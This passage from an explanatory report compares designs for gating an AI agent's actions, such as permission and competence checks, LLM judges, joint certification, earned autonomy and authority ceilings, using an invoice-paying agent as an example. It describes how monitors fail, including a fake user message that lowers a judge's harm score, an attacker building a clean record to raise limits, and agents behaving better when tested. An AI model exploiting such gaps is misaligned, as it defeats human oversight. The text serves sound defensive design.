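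This remains true when the checks make mistakes, as long as each outputs only yes or no. A gate that requires a yes from both is two checks in series, even if one program runs them. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes such a gate, called JevAct. Ordinary code works out facts such as dates and amounts from tool records. A separate model gives probabilities for questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the change, and JevAct converts each probability to yes or no. JevAct sends a call back to the agent if the code finds a violation or the answers break the policy.

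In one trial on 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 50 per cent without JevAct, 57 per cent with the model's questions alone, 68 per cent with the code alone and 72 per cent with both. Adding the questions to the code gained only two tasks, and two separate programs could have produced the same gain.

A joint check can give a different result from two separate checks when the result of one changes how strict the other should be. Under Chow's rule, for example, a higher spending limit calls for a lower chance of error. If a review costs 5 euros and a wrong payment could lose the full 5,000 euros that the agent may spend, the agent should pay without review only if the chance of error is below 0.1 per cent. The competence check therefore needs the spending limit as an input, but a separate permission check could supply it.

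A joint gate can also differ from two separate checks when the answers are uncertain, but only if the uncertainty affects the decision. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a gate that tries every possible value of each unknown fact. If they all lead to the same action, the gate authorises it, and otherwise it abstains. Suppose a blurred invoice shows 4,?00 euros. The total is below 5,000 whatever the missing digit is, so the digit doesn't affect the permission check. But each digit calls for a different payment, so the invoice should go to a clerk.

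### Counting the errors of two checks

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 30 are out of scope only, 50 are beyond its competence only, 10 are both, and 910 are sound. The permission check misses 10 per cent of the out-of-scope actions and falsely blocks 2 per cent of the permitted ones. The competence check misses 30 per cent of the actions beyond the agent's competence and falsely blocks 10 per cent of the others. The table shows how many actions get through on average if the two checks err independently.

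| Kind of action | Number | Pass the permission check alone | Pass the competence check alone | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only out of scope | 30 | 3 | 27 | 2.7 |
| Only beyond competence | 50 | 49 | 15 | 14.7 |
| Both | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Sound | 910 | 892 | 819 | 803 |

Together, the checks let through about 18 of the 90 bad actions, compared with 53 for the permission check alone and 45 for the competence check alone. They also stop about 107 sound actions, more than either check would stop by itself.

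The two miss rates multiply only for the 10 actions that fail both tests, so the chance that both checks miss one of these is 10 per cent of 30 per cent, or 3 per cent. Each of the other 80 bad actions fails one test, so the other check can stop it only by a false block. For example, the competence check misses 15 of the 50 actions that are beyond the agent's competence but within its permissions, and the permission check falsely blocks, on average, 0.3 of those 15.

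If the misses were perfectly correlated, the competence check would miss every action that the permission check missed among the 10. One of them would then get through instead of 0.3, and the total would rise from 17.7 to 18.4. The company would gain far more by halving the competence check's miss rate, which would stop about 7 more bad actions.

Actions that fail only one test may be common in practice. JevAct's developers labelled 260 proposed changes from development runs and found 101 incorrect ones. A gate that relied only on the questions drawn from the policy would have let 42 of these through, because those questions did not cover what the user had asked for.

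### When two checks miss the same actions

The usual argument for several layers of protection is that their failure rates multiply, which requires that the layers fail independently and that each can stop the same failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of a safety technique that fails 1 per cent of the time. Five such techniques, if independent, would all fail together only once in ten billion times. A permission check and a competence check mostly stop different failures, so the argument applies better to two competence checks.

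Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks for the same kind of danger miss the same action. The test used 560 actions that a gate should block. One check consisted of 174 pattern-matching rules applied to the action's text, and the others were language model judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
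|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges shared about half their misses. Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company. This differs somewhat from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models' errors coincide more when they share a developer. The paper also found that errors coincide more among accurate models, so using better judges may not make their errors more independent.

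Making one check more accurate does not always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. They added nothing when the layer was combined with groups of three judges, because at least one judge in every group already caught the actions those rules flagged.

Yang's statistical tests found no visible correlation between the rules' failures and the judges' failures, but this does not establish that they fail independently. Nobody tested the checks against attacks adapted to them. On a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that the rules were not written for, the rules missed 46 of 87, so they may be too weak to help much there even if they do fail independently of the judges.

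The invoice company could add a second competence check with the same error rates as the first. If the two checks' misses were independent, the number of permitted actions that pass despite being beyond the agent's competence would fall from 14.7 to 4.4. If the second check also missed half of the actions the first one missed, about 7 would still pass. In either case false blocks would increase, from 107 to about 188 if those errors were independent. A second check that works differently, such as comparing the amount with a purchase order, is therefore more useful than another model reading the same invoice.

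A joint gate that uses one language model for both checks loses this advantage. In the invented example, the loss would be less than one action in 1,000. It could be much larger under attack, because text that misleads the model about permission may also mislead it about competence.

### Two small doubts

A joint gate can catch more errors when the checks report probabilities. Suppose the company requires 95 per cent confidence from each check, and an invoice gets exactly 95 per cent from both. The payment passes both checks, but the chance that it is both permitted and correct may be as low as 90 per cent. This happens if the 5 per cent of cases that lack permission and the 5 per cent that the agent gets wrong do not overlap.

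The company could guarantee 95 per cent confidence that both conditions hold by raising the standard for each to 97.5 per cent. Separate checks would then stop an invoice with 99.9 per cent confidence that the agent has permission and 96 per cent confidence that it is competent. A joint check could allow this invoice, because the chance that both conditions hold is at least 95.9 per cent.

At the same level of safety, a joint check can let through more sound actions than two separate checks, because it can allow more doubt about either competence or permission when there is less about the other. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and language models' stated confidence usually needs correction first.

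### CAGE: when two tolerable errors combine

The best case for a joint check comes from *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026), which tests a joint gate against separate checks. It considers an agent that acts on a record returned by another tool. The record contains categories, such as the source of the data, and numbers, such as a risk score. Either may be slightly wrong when the gate reads it. For example, the source label may be outdated, or the score may have changed since it was calculated.

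In the paper's example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a recorded risk score of 0.46 from a credit check. The policy allows approval for scores up to 0.60 from that source. However, the data may actually have come from a sanctions screen, for which the threshold is 0.52. The true score may also be up to 0.10 higher than recorded.

| What is wrong with the record | Highest possible score | Threshold | May the agent approve? |
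|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Only the score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Only the source | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| The score and the source | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

A check that allows only for errors in the score would approve the transaction, and so would a check that allows only for errors in the source. But the policy forbids the transaction if both errors occur at once. Delattre and colleagues' first theorem is that separate certificates for each kind of error do not guarantee safety when the errors combine.

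The proof shows for which scores this happens. Let x be the recorded score, q the threshold for the recorded source, Δ the shift to the stricter threshold, and ε the largest drift in the score.

1. The score check passes when x + ε ≤ q, so x can be at most q − ε.
2. The source check passes when x ≤ q − Δ.
3. With both errors, the action is forbidden when x + ε > q − Δ, so x must be above q − Δ − ε.

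All three conditions hold when x is above q − Δ − ε and no higher than the smaller of q − ε and q − Δ. In the example, that means scores above 0.42 and up to 0.50. The width of this range is the smaller of Δ and ε, here 0.08. If the threshold doesn't depend on the source, or the score can't drift, the range disappears and separate checks are enough.

CAGE catches errors that separate checks miss by testing the errors together. It lists every source the record might really have, adds the largest possible drift to the score, and compares the result with each source's threshold. The action runs only if it passes every comparison. In the example, the score passes for the credit check but fails for the sanctions screen, so CAGE sends the transaction to a person.

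A plain rule that approves these records only up to 0.42 would make the same decisions. The protection comes from counting both errors in one test, which a company can do without a new kind of gate. CAGE is more useful when a record has many categories and numbers, because working out every safe limit by hand would be tedious and easy to get wrong.

The exact version of CAGE requires a policy written as code, with limits of a simple mathematical form. Other versions replace the policy with a trained model. They guarantee that the model's output stays the same under the permitted errors, but that output may still be wrong about what the policy allows.

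### The invoice company's monthly cap

The company's current limit of 5,000 euros has no such gap, because the permission check tests the amount the agent is about to pay. A monthly cap could create one. Suppose the agent may pay up to 20,000 euros a month to an established supplier and up to 18,000 to a new one. The record lists the supplier as established and puts the month's total, including the proposed payment, at 17,000 euros, but it may be missing up to 2,500 euros of recent payments.

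If only the total is wrong, it could be 19,500 euros, which is below the cap for an established supplier. If only the supplier's status is wrong, the total of 17,000 is below the 18,000 cap for a new supplier. If both are wrong, the payment takes the total to 19,500, which exceeds the new supplier's cap. The company would need to test the two possible errors together or reserve a margin for both.

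### What CAGE stopped

Delattre and colleagues tested CAGE on a real rule from OpenFisca, an open-source project that turns legislation into code. The rule sets income ceilings for a French social housing scheme based on household size and zone of residence. Differences between zones ranged from 5,029 to 34,543 euros for households of one to six people.

The separate checks and the joint check gave different results in 1,773 of 20,000 generated cases. A point check, which assumes the record is correct, granted all 1,773, while the exact joint check granted none.

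All 1,773 cases involved households that qualified according to their records, so a point check was bound to grant them. A grant would be wrong only if the record had both the zone and the income wrong in the harmful direction. If the record was right, CAGE refused someone who qualified. The count therefore measures how often two small errors could change the answer, not how often the point check was wrong.

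In other tests, the researchers made the worst permitted errors happen. In a simulated finance pipeline, separate checks of the two kinds of error prevented none of the unsafe approvals, while the joint check prevented all of them. The researchers also ran 100 vulnerable transactions through Marble, an open-source engine that screens payments for fraud and money laundering. All 100 unsafe approvals went through without CAGE, and none went through with it.

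Asking a language model to consider everything at once was a poor substitute. The researchers told a 32-billion-parameter model exactly how large the errors could be and asked it to assume the worst. On average, it allowed 44 per cent of the actions it should have refused. Across three harmless rewordings of the instruction, that share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

### What it cost in refused actions

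On ordinary card transactions, the exact version of CAGE approved 57 per cent of the proposed actions and sent the rest to people. On server monitoring data, it approved 46 per cent. The versions that rely on a trained model approved only 2 to 14 per cent in other settings.

Some of the refused actions would have been unsafe even if the records were correct, but the gate refused many others only because an error in the records might have made them unsafe. Delattre and colleagues prove that any gate with the same guarantee must refuse these too. Better data would reduce these refusals. If the company can update a score just before each decision, it can assume a smaller drift and approve more actions.

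The trained versions also refused actions unnecessarily. In one comparison, the main trained version allowed about 65 per cent of the actions that were safe under every permitted error, whereas the exact version allowed them all. The housing results are harder to interpret because the paper reports that the exact check allowed 22 per cent of such cases at the larger error setting, when by the paper's own definitions it should have allowed all of them. The figure may be a share of all cases.

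### What CAGE leaves unchecked

CAGE handles uncertainty in the data that permission depends on. It does not test the agent's skill in general, so it would let the misread handwritten invoice through. It would also let the agent approve the wrong transaction after misunderstanding the request, as long as the policy permits that approval.

The guarantee also holds only if the errors stay within the assumed limits. The main tests allowed for one wrong category and a drift of 0.10 on a standardised scale. In the card data, scores could drift further after about ten seconds. Wrong approvals made up 1.8 per cent of decisions with data up to a minute old and 7.1 per cent with data up to 120 days old. A completely false record can fall so far outside the limits that CAGE approves it.

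The researchers also did not measure how common the problem is in working agents. They searched published descriptions of agent tools and found 31 candidates among 622 tools that return structured data. None of the 31 had a documented threshold that depends on the source of the data. The housing scheme does set different limits for different categories, but those categories are based on where the applicant lives, not on the source of the data. CAGE shows that separate checks can fail in this way, but it is unknown how many companies need the joint check.

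### Delegation envelopes

The errors in CAGE have fixed limits. Often nobody can set such limits, for example on how badly an agent may have misunderstood a request, and a gate has to work with probabilities. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a joint test for this case. They define a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action lies inside it when four conditions hold:

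- the action matches what the user asked for;
- the agent relied on evidence that the organisation accepts;
- the agent used a permitted method;
- the organisation has given it the authority.

If a gate can determine all four exactly, this is another set of checks in series. When they are uncertain, the rule becomes:

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

R is the severity of the action, and α(R) is the confidence the action requires, which never falls as severity rises. As in Chow's rule, the required confidence depends on what is at stake.

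Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip. It may place a temporary hold on a fare, but it needs approval to buy a ticket outside its limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gate assigns a 98 per cent probability to each of the four conditions. The probability that all four are met is then between 92 and 98 per cent. If a hold requires 90 per cent and a purchase 99 per cent, the agent can place the hold but needs approval to buy the ticket. Four separate checks that each required 95 per cent would have allowed both.

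None of the four conditions covers how well the agent does the task, which Armesto and Kolb treat as a separate matter. They call a wrong or weak answer to a clear request "undersearch", and an answer that looks competent but that the agent was not entitled to act on "misclosure". For example, an agent commits misclosure if it finds a cheaper flight by relying on an outdated travel policy. A gate that checks both permission and competence would need a fifth condition, that the agent is reliable enough at this action.

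The envelope can also cover a sequence of actions. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid the employee from doing both for the same payment. Each step would pass any check applied to that step alone. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover the order of the steps and their total risk.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It does not show how to estimate the probability that all the conditions hold. Multiplying separate estimates for each condition is correct only if the conditions are independent, but a single misunderstanding of the request could violate several at once.

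### High confidence and doubtful permission

A joint check that produces a single score may let high confidence in the agent's competence offset doubt about its permission. How serious this problem is depends on how the check combines competence and permission. The table applies three possible rules for combining them to four invented actions. The middle rule multiplies the two probabilities, as if they were independent.

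| Chance that the action is permitted | Chance that the agent gets it right | Average of at least 90% | Chance that both hold of at least 90% | Minimums of 98% for permission and 90% for competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 99% | Allow | Stop | Stop |
| 92% | 99% | Allow | Allow | Stop |
| 99% | 92% | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 98% | 91% | Allow | Stop | Allow |

An average allows the first action despite an 18 per cent chance that nobody authorised it. A joint probability is safer, because the chance that both conditions hold can't exceed the chance of the less likely one. Armesto and Kolb's rule has this protection, but a high probability for one condition can still partly offset a lower probability for the other. The second action passes the joint test only because the agent is so likely to get it right.

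If only expected cost matters, and an unauthorised payment costs as much as a mistaken one, the gate should treat the second and third actions alike because they have the same chance of going wrong. However, the agent's skill is not evidence of what the finance director decided, and the director may accept an 8 per cent chance of a misread invoice but not an 8 per cent chance that the agent is exceeding its mandate.

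Separate minimum standards preserve that choice because high competence can't make up for insufficient permission, or the reverse. The company can still add a joint standard, which would stop the fourth action because its two doubts are acceptable individually but too high combined. With separate minimums, the gate can also report which one failed, so that doubts about permission go to the director and doubts about the reading go to a clerk.

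Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, shows that the problem occurs in published designs. One vendor's introductory example adds three risk probabilities with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. If the filter assigns an 85 per cent probability that a message asks for credentials, that risk adds only 0.38 to the total, so the message gets through when the other two risks are low.

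Zabolotnii applied those weights to 63 file changes that a gate should stop a programming agent from making. The weighted score let through 56 of them. A gate with a separate requirement for each risk let through none, and wrongly refused 2 of 87 harmless changes. Zabolotnii wrote both the gate and the test cases, so that result is weak evidence of how the gate would do elsewhere. The comparison between the two rules is more informative because both received the same signals.

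When each signal is either yes or no, a weighted score stops the same actions as separate requirements only if its threshold is no higher than its smallest weight. At or below that level, any one signal is enough to stop an action. If the threshold is higher, an action that sets off only the signal with the smallest weight is allowed, because good results on the other checks offset the bad one.

A single score can also mix up claims of authority with evidence of harm. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a language model rated each tool call from 0 to 10 and held any that scored 3 or more for a person to review. When researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the score fell below 3, so the action would have run without review. OpenAI's Codex made a related error when it approved actions that its checker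 had rated as poorly authorised.

Separate requirements do not help if no detector responds to the fault. Zabolotnii had another company's model write 79 further harmful changes without access to the gate's code. The gate with separate requirements let through 35, and a weighted score with the best possible settings let through the same 35. On inspection, 19 were flaws in the test or cases that the detectors were not designed to catch. No detector responded to the other 16, which included passwords inside database addresses and settings that silently switched off a program's tests.

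## Should evidence of competence change what an agent may do?

A long record of correct payments could reasonably persuade the finance director to let the invoice agent pay larger sums. Some published designs give an agent more powers as it performs well, while others treat skill and permission as separate. A third approach lets good performance expand an agent's powers, but only up to a limit that performance cannot raise.

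### Earned autonomy

The Cloud Security Alliance, an association that publishes security guidance, sets out a detailed scheme of the first kind in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026). The scheme treats agents as "digital employees" who work their way up through four levels.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main conditions for promotion to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | None, since agents start here |
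| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once a person approves | Two weeks as an Intern |
| Senior | Act within set limits and notify people afterwards | Four weeks as a Junior, accuracy above 95 per cent, a penetration test |
| Principal | Act alone within an approved domain | Eight weeks as a Senior, accuracy above 99 per cent, adversarial testing, approval from a risk committee |

Every promotion also requires a record free of critical incidents and approval from the agent's technical and business owners. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

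For a Junior agent, the framework measures accuracy by how often people accept its recommendations. In the framework's one case study, a healthcare IT team approved more than 95 per cent of an agent's recommendations unchanged, but the account does not report how many of those were wrong. An agent could pass the 95 per cent mark simply because approval fatigue had led its reviewers to stop reading. The 99 per cent mark, which allows an error rate of up to 1 per cent, may also be too low, since the invoice agent in the earlier example was competent to pay only if its error rate was below 0.6 per cent.

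AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends a narrower version in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. At first, a person decides on every high-consequence action, such as a financial transaction. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the agent does well for long enough, people review its actions afterwards instead of approving them in advance, and eventually the agent acts alone. This freedom applies only to that type of operation, and people can withdraw it. Recorded outcomes are better evidence than an acceptance rate because they can reveal mistaken approvals.

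AWS also expects some limits on agents' autonomy to remain for the foreseeable future, however much trust an agent has earned, because the consequences of certain actions would be unacceptable.

### Separating skill from permission

Eide and Holt sum up their position on robots as "capability is not permission", but their scheme still lets a robot's skill affect what it may do. Before a robot can deliver meals in a care home without constant supervision, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours there. It must also average no more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours and, when something goes wrong, follow the prescribed fallback steps at least 98 per cent of the time.

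Over exactly 400 hours, that rate allows one intervention. If interventions occur independently, a robot whose true intervention rate is nearly five times the permitted rate still has a 5 per cent chance of passing. Eide and Holt propose the thresholds for others to test and have not validated them.

They do set some limits that good performance cannot change. A robot that physically assists people always needs live supervision. A robot that keeps learning on site can never reach the autonomy level open to one with frozen software, because its behaviour may have changed since the assessors tested it.

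*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) separates competence from permission more carefully. Before an organisation deploys an agent, it needs proof that the agent can do the work; permission under law, contract and company policy; and a decision by someone accountable for the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others. The organisation may narrow an agent's powers as a protective step, but widening them always requires a new decision. In the paper's example of a fictional bank, an assistant can look up a client's accounts freely but needs the client's approval for every payment.

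In Cuneo and colleagues' method, evidence of skill informs the decision to widen an agent's powers but never widens them automatically. The drawback is that someone must decide each time, and an agent that is ready for more work has to wait. The researchers have not tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

### A ceiling that performance cannot move

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that evidence of competence may widen an agent's powers automatically, but only within limits that a person has already accepted. A user's grant fixes three things:

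- an authority ceiling B, the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under the grant;
- an initial active authority P₀, the part of B that is in force at the start;
- a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change in the agent or its situation that the grant survives.

While the agent works, the system can propose a new active authority. A proposal that only removes rights takes effect at once. Any other proposal, including one that swaps one right for another, needs the kind of evidence that the grant specifies. The gate then cuts the proposal down to whatever lies within the ceiling:

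active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

Suppose the finance director sets the ceiling at 5,000 euros per invoice and the initial limit at 500 euros. After 200 correct payments, the system proposes a limit of 2,000 euros, which takes effect because it is below the ceiling. If the system later proposes 8,000 euros, the gate reduces it to 5,000 euros. Only a new grant from the director can raise the ceiling. Progent requires approval for every expansion, whereas here the director has approved everything up to the ceiling in advance.

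### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot escape its ceiling by changing. They make four assumptions:

1. The gate checks every action that could have a protected effect, such as a payment.
2. The effects that the gate verifies for an action, Req(a), include everything the action will actually do, Eff(a).
3. Every active authority, including any that the agent delegates, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
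4. The agent cannot alter the gate.

Under these assumptions, every protected effect lies within at least one user-issued ceiling, however much the agent's model, memory or tools change. For an action that the gate allows under an active authority P, the proof is a single chain:

Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

The first link in the chain is the second assumption, and the third link is the third assumption. The second link holds because the gate allows an action only if its requested effects lie within the active authority. The chain covers every protected effect because the gate checks every action and the agent cannot tamper with the gate.

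The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the result. A longer version in the paper derives the third assumption from the cut at the ceiling and the attenuation of delegated authority. The second assumption is harder to satisfy. Suppose a programming agent may run tests but not use the network. Someone then adds a service that sends test results to an outside server, and the gate doesn't detect the change. It still treats test runs as purely local, so it allows them all, and each one sends data out. Zhang and Zhang use this example to prove that if the gate lacks an accurate view of the agent's tools, there is no limit to the number of forbidden effects.

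The theorem also covers only single effects, so an agent could read a secret under one grant and disclose it in a message sent under another, with both actions inside their ceilings. A misread payment of 4,400 euros is inside the ceiling too.

### Evidence an agent can produce about itself

Suppose the invoice agent's limit rises from 500 to 2,000 euros after 200 correct payments, and to 5,000 after another 200. An attacker who controls the agent can have it pay 400 invoices correctly and then misuse up to 5,000 euros per invoice. So even on the first day, when the active limit is 500 euros, the director can guarantee only that an attacker will never misuse more than 5,000 euros per invoice.

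Zhang and Zhang turn this into a general method for finding what a grant guarantees:

1. Start with the initial authority.
2. Add any authority within the ceiling for which the agent could produce the required evidence, using only the authority found so far.
3. Repeat until there is nothing more to add.

If the agent can produce the evidence for every level, the method ends at the ceiling, and the director has no guarantee of a lower limit. The method stops below the ceiling if a step requires something the agent cannot supply, such as a person's signature, a test that someone else controls or a waiting period. For example, if the director must sign to raise the limit to 5,000 euros and there is no other way to get a limit above 2,000, the guaranteed limit stays at 2,000 until the director signs.

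Evidence from the agent's own work is still useful against ordinary mistakes. While the limit is 500 euros, an honest misreading can cost at most 500 euros. The evidence doesn't have to withstand an attacker, because even if all of it is false, the limit can only rise to a ceiling that the director has already accepted. But a director who could not accept losing 5,000 euros on an invoice should not set the ceiling that high and rely on the lower starting limit for protection.

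Active authority also tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because past successes remain on the record. Zhang and Zhang therefore recommend a decay rule, such as removing any right the agent has not used for a set number of steps. Decay limits the damage from mistakes but leaves the guarantee unchanged, since the agent can earn the right back in the same way.

By the same reasoning, a scheme of earned autonomy guarantees only that an agent stays within the highest level it can reach through its own conduct. This objection applies only partly to the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, where people must approve each promotion and an agent needs security tests to become a Senior or a Principal. Those requirements keep the guarantee at the agent's current level, as long as the people and tests are independent of the agent. If a risk committee signs off after reading only accuracy figures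 that the agent produced, its approval adds little.

Zhang and Zhang report no measurements, so it is unknown how often agents keep permissions that no longer suit them, or how often the gate would interrupt harmless work. They offer no general method for choosing the ceiling. If it is too high, the guarantee is worth little, and if it is too low, the agent keeps having to stop and ask.

### Changes that end a grant

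A ceiling limits what an agent can do, but the agent may have changed since the director assessed it. If a change occurs that is not on the transition envelope's list, the gate suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action would be far below the ceiling.

Zhang and Zhang identify six kinds of change that a gate should look for. The table applies them to the invoice company.

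| Kind of change | Example at the invoice company | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The company switches to a new language model | Test the agent again |
| Capability | The agent gains access to a second bank account | Work out afresh what it can do, and limit it |
| Delegation | The agent passes some invoices to a helper agent | Give the helper only the rights its part requires |
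| Task or phase | The agent moves from preparing payments to sending them | Require separate permission to send |
| Trust context | The agent saves text from a supplier's email as a standing instruction | Record the source, and review it before large payments |
| Enforcement | Someone turns off the payment log | Stop until someone with higher authority approves |

When the agent moves from preparing payments to sending them, its model, tools and memory stay the same, so a gate that ended grants only when the list of tools changed would leave the grant in place. Ending the grant after any change at all would suspend the agent every time it saved a note.

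Choosing the list is difficult because two changes can be harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, installing a software package and editing a settings file might together open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang call this the main open problem in their model. A gate also can't respond to a change it doesn't detect. For example, a company that provides a model through its own servers may replace the model without telling customers.

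### Evidence that no longer applies

An agent's powers may become too wide even though neither the agent nor its task has changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, addresses this by asking two questions about every piece of evidence. It must be valid, meaning for instance that it is authentic and has not expired. It must also be applicable, meaning that present conditions match the ones it depends on. The system then works out the agent's authority as follows:

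1. It selects the evidence that is both valid and applicable.
2. It determines which claims this evidence supports, for example that the agent trades safely on its own.
3. It applies the organisation's policy on how much authority those claims justify.
4. It keeps the result within a ceiling that the person responsible has declared.

Shajari credits Zhang and Zhang with the idea of setting a fixed limit on an agent's authority and using evidence to expand that authority within the limit. Shajari adds an explicit path from evidence to authority, which lets the system recalculate that authority when conditions change.

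In Shajari's main example, tests have shown that a trading agent is safe to work alone when price volatility is below one threshold and liquidity, the ease of buying and selling without moving the price, is above another. A severe disruption then takes the market past both thresholds, while the agent's model, strategy, tools and credentials stay the same. The test results are still accurate, but they apply to a calmer market and no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. The system therefore ends the agent's authority to place live orders. The agent may still analyse shares and propose simulated trades worth less than $1,000, subject to human approval. When the market returns to the tested conditions, the evidence applies again and the agent can regain its authority.

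Many changes do not affect an agent's authority. If the trading account runs low on money, the agent may be unable to place an order, but its authority stays the same unless the evidence or policy depends on the balance.

The method has several weaknesses, most of which Shajari acknowledges. If nobody detects the disruption, the agent keeps its full authority. An attacker can also fake signs of trouble to make the system cut the agent's authority and halt legitimate work. And an agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in real trading, so evidence can pass both questions and still mislead.

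### What the trading tests showed

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. The declared ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy initially let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000. When the test changed the market setting from "normal" to an unfamiliar state, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent lost its authority to trade live. When the setting returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier authority. The prototype also rejected an order that had been approved before the agent's authority shrank.

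Replacing the agent's model also reduced its authority, though Shajari does not report by how much. In a control test, changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect.

Another test gave two policies the same evidence after the same change in the market. The cautious policy limited orders to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Evidence alone therefore doesn't determine how much authority an agent should have, because someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

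These tests show that the prototype follows its rules. Shajari designed the framework, the prototype and the tests, and nobody has validated them independently. The market test supplied the change as a setting, so it did not examine whether the system could recognise a real disruption. It also did not measure whether the lower limit prevented losses. A hand-written rule that cut the limit whenever the market setting changed would have passed the same test. Shajari accepts that the framework has not yet been compared with well-designed alternatives of this kind.

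The prototype also only removed and restored authority. No test had an agent start with little authority and gain more through good work, so the results are not evidence for earned autonomy. Shajari warns that success in simulated trading would justify at most a small, closely monitored step into live trading, because a simulation may not reproduce real losses, failed orders or the agent's own effect on prices.

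### A year without error

Suppose the invoice agent has paid 6,000 typed invoices in a year and the company knows of no mistakes. The agent's ceiling is 5,000 euros per invoice and its active limit is 2,000. The director is considering raising the active limit to 5,000, or even issuing a new grant with a limit of 20,000.

The value of the record depends on how many payments clerks checked. If they checked all 6,000, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.05 per cent on invoices of this kind. If they checked a random tenth, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below 0.5 per cent. Cuneo and colleagues note that an absence of incidents is meaningful only if the organisation could have detected failures. Suppliers will complain if the agent underpays them, but some may not report an overpayment.

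By the earlier calculation from Chow's rule, the error rate must be below 0.1 per cent to pay 5,000 euros without review, and below 0.025 per cent to pay 20,000 euros. A year in which clerks checked every payment would therefore justify the 5,000-euro limit but not the 20,000-euro one. If clerks checked only a tenth of the payments, the record would not justify either limit.

The positions differ on who must act before the limit rises:

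- Under the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, an agent that began the year as an Intern could have become a Principal after 14 weeks, if it passed the tests and the required people approved.
- Under AWS's principles, clerks could stop approving typed invoices in advance and review them afterwards. Handwritten invoices would still need approval.
- Under Cuneo and colleagues' method, the limit would stay at 2,000 euros until someone accountable made a new decision.
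- Under Zhang and Zhang's model, the limit could rise to 5,000 euros automatically if the record met the conditions in the grant. Going to 20,000 would require a new grant.

An agent's accuracy on a year of honest invoices is also weak evidence that it can resist attacks. A dishonest supplier could send accurate invoices for months to help the agent earn a higher limit, then send one with hidden instructions. This is a strong reason not to raise the ceiling because of the agent's record, even if the record is excellent.

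### The same agent after a model upgrade

The company now replaces the agent's language model with a newer one that scores higher on public benchmarks. The agent keeps its name, credentials and tools, but its clean record came from the old model. The new one may be better on average and still misread invoices that the old one read correctly.

In describing its levels, the Cloud Security Alliance says that an incident triggers demotion but doesn't mention a change of model. An agent at the Principal level could therefore keep its powers after its model changed, until something went wrong. AWS calls for automated testing after every model update, and Cuneo and colleagues require reassessing whatever the change affects.

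Under Zhang and Zhang's framework, the result depends on whether the director listed a change of model in the transition envelope. If not, the gate suspends the grant and payments stop. If so, the grant continues and the ceiling stays at 5,000 euros. The active limit may also stay the same, because the framework always permits a reduction but doesn't require one. The new model could then use a limit that its predecessor earned.

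Shajari's distinction closes this gap. The year's record is still valid, but it applies only to the old model, so the active limit falls to whatever the remaining evidence justifies. The agent might then only be allowed to prepare payments for a clerk to approve.

The company can run the new model on a random sample of its 6,000 old invoices, without sending any money, instead of waiting another year to restore the 5,000-euro limit. If clerks checked all the payments, it already knows the right answers. If the model reads 2,995 invoices without a mistake, the company can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such invoices is below 0.1 per cent, which is enough for that limit. This works only if nobody used those invoices to train or adjust the new model, and if future invoices resemble them. The company would also need separate tests with planted instructions.

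Passing these tests would show that the new model is competent, but the director still decides whether the mandate covers it. The director can decide this in advance by writing the mandate to cover any upgrade that passes the tests. The company could also run a few hundred of the old invoices through the agent every week, which could help it notice if the provider changed the model without announcing it.

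## In what order should the checks run, and what should follow a refusal?

When an action has to pass every check, the order of the checks doesn't change which actions get through, but it does affect how long the gate takes, what each check reads and which problem the gate reports when it stops an action. The reported problem matters because a payment above the agent's limit and an invoice in illegible handwriting should go to different people.

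### The steps of a joint gate

A joint gate could handle each proposed action as follows:

1. Fix the exact call. The gate copies the tool's name and every argument, replaces names with what they refer to, such as a supplier with an account number, and notes the version of each record the agent relied on.
2. Apply the hard permission limits. Ordinary code checks that the grant is still in force, the supplier is on the list and the amount is within the limit.
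3. Judge any remaining question of scope. If the request was vague, a model compares it with the call, or the gate prepares a question for the user.
4. Test competence for this action. The gate checks the operating conditions, then the unfamiliarity of the input and the agent's confidence. The error limit depends on what a mistake would cost.
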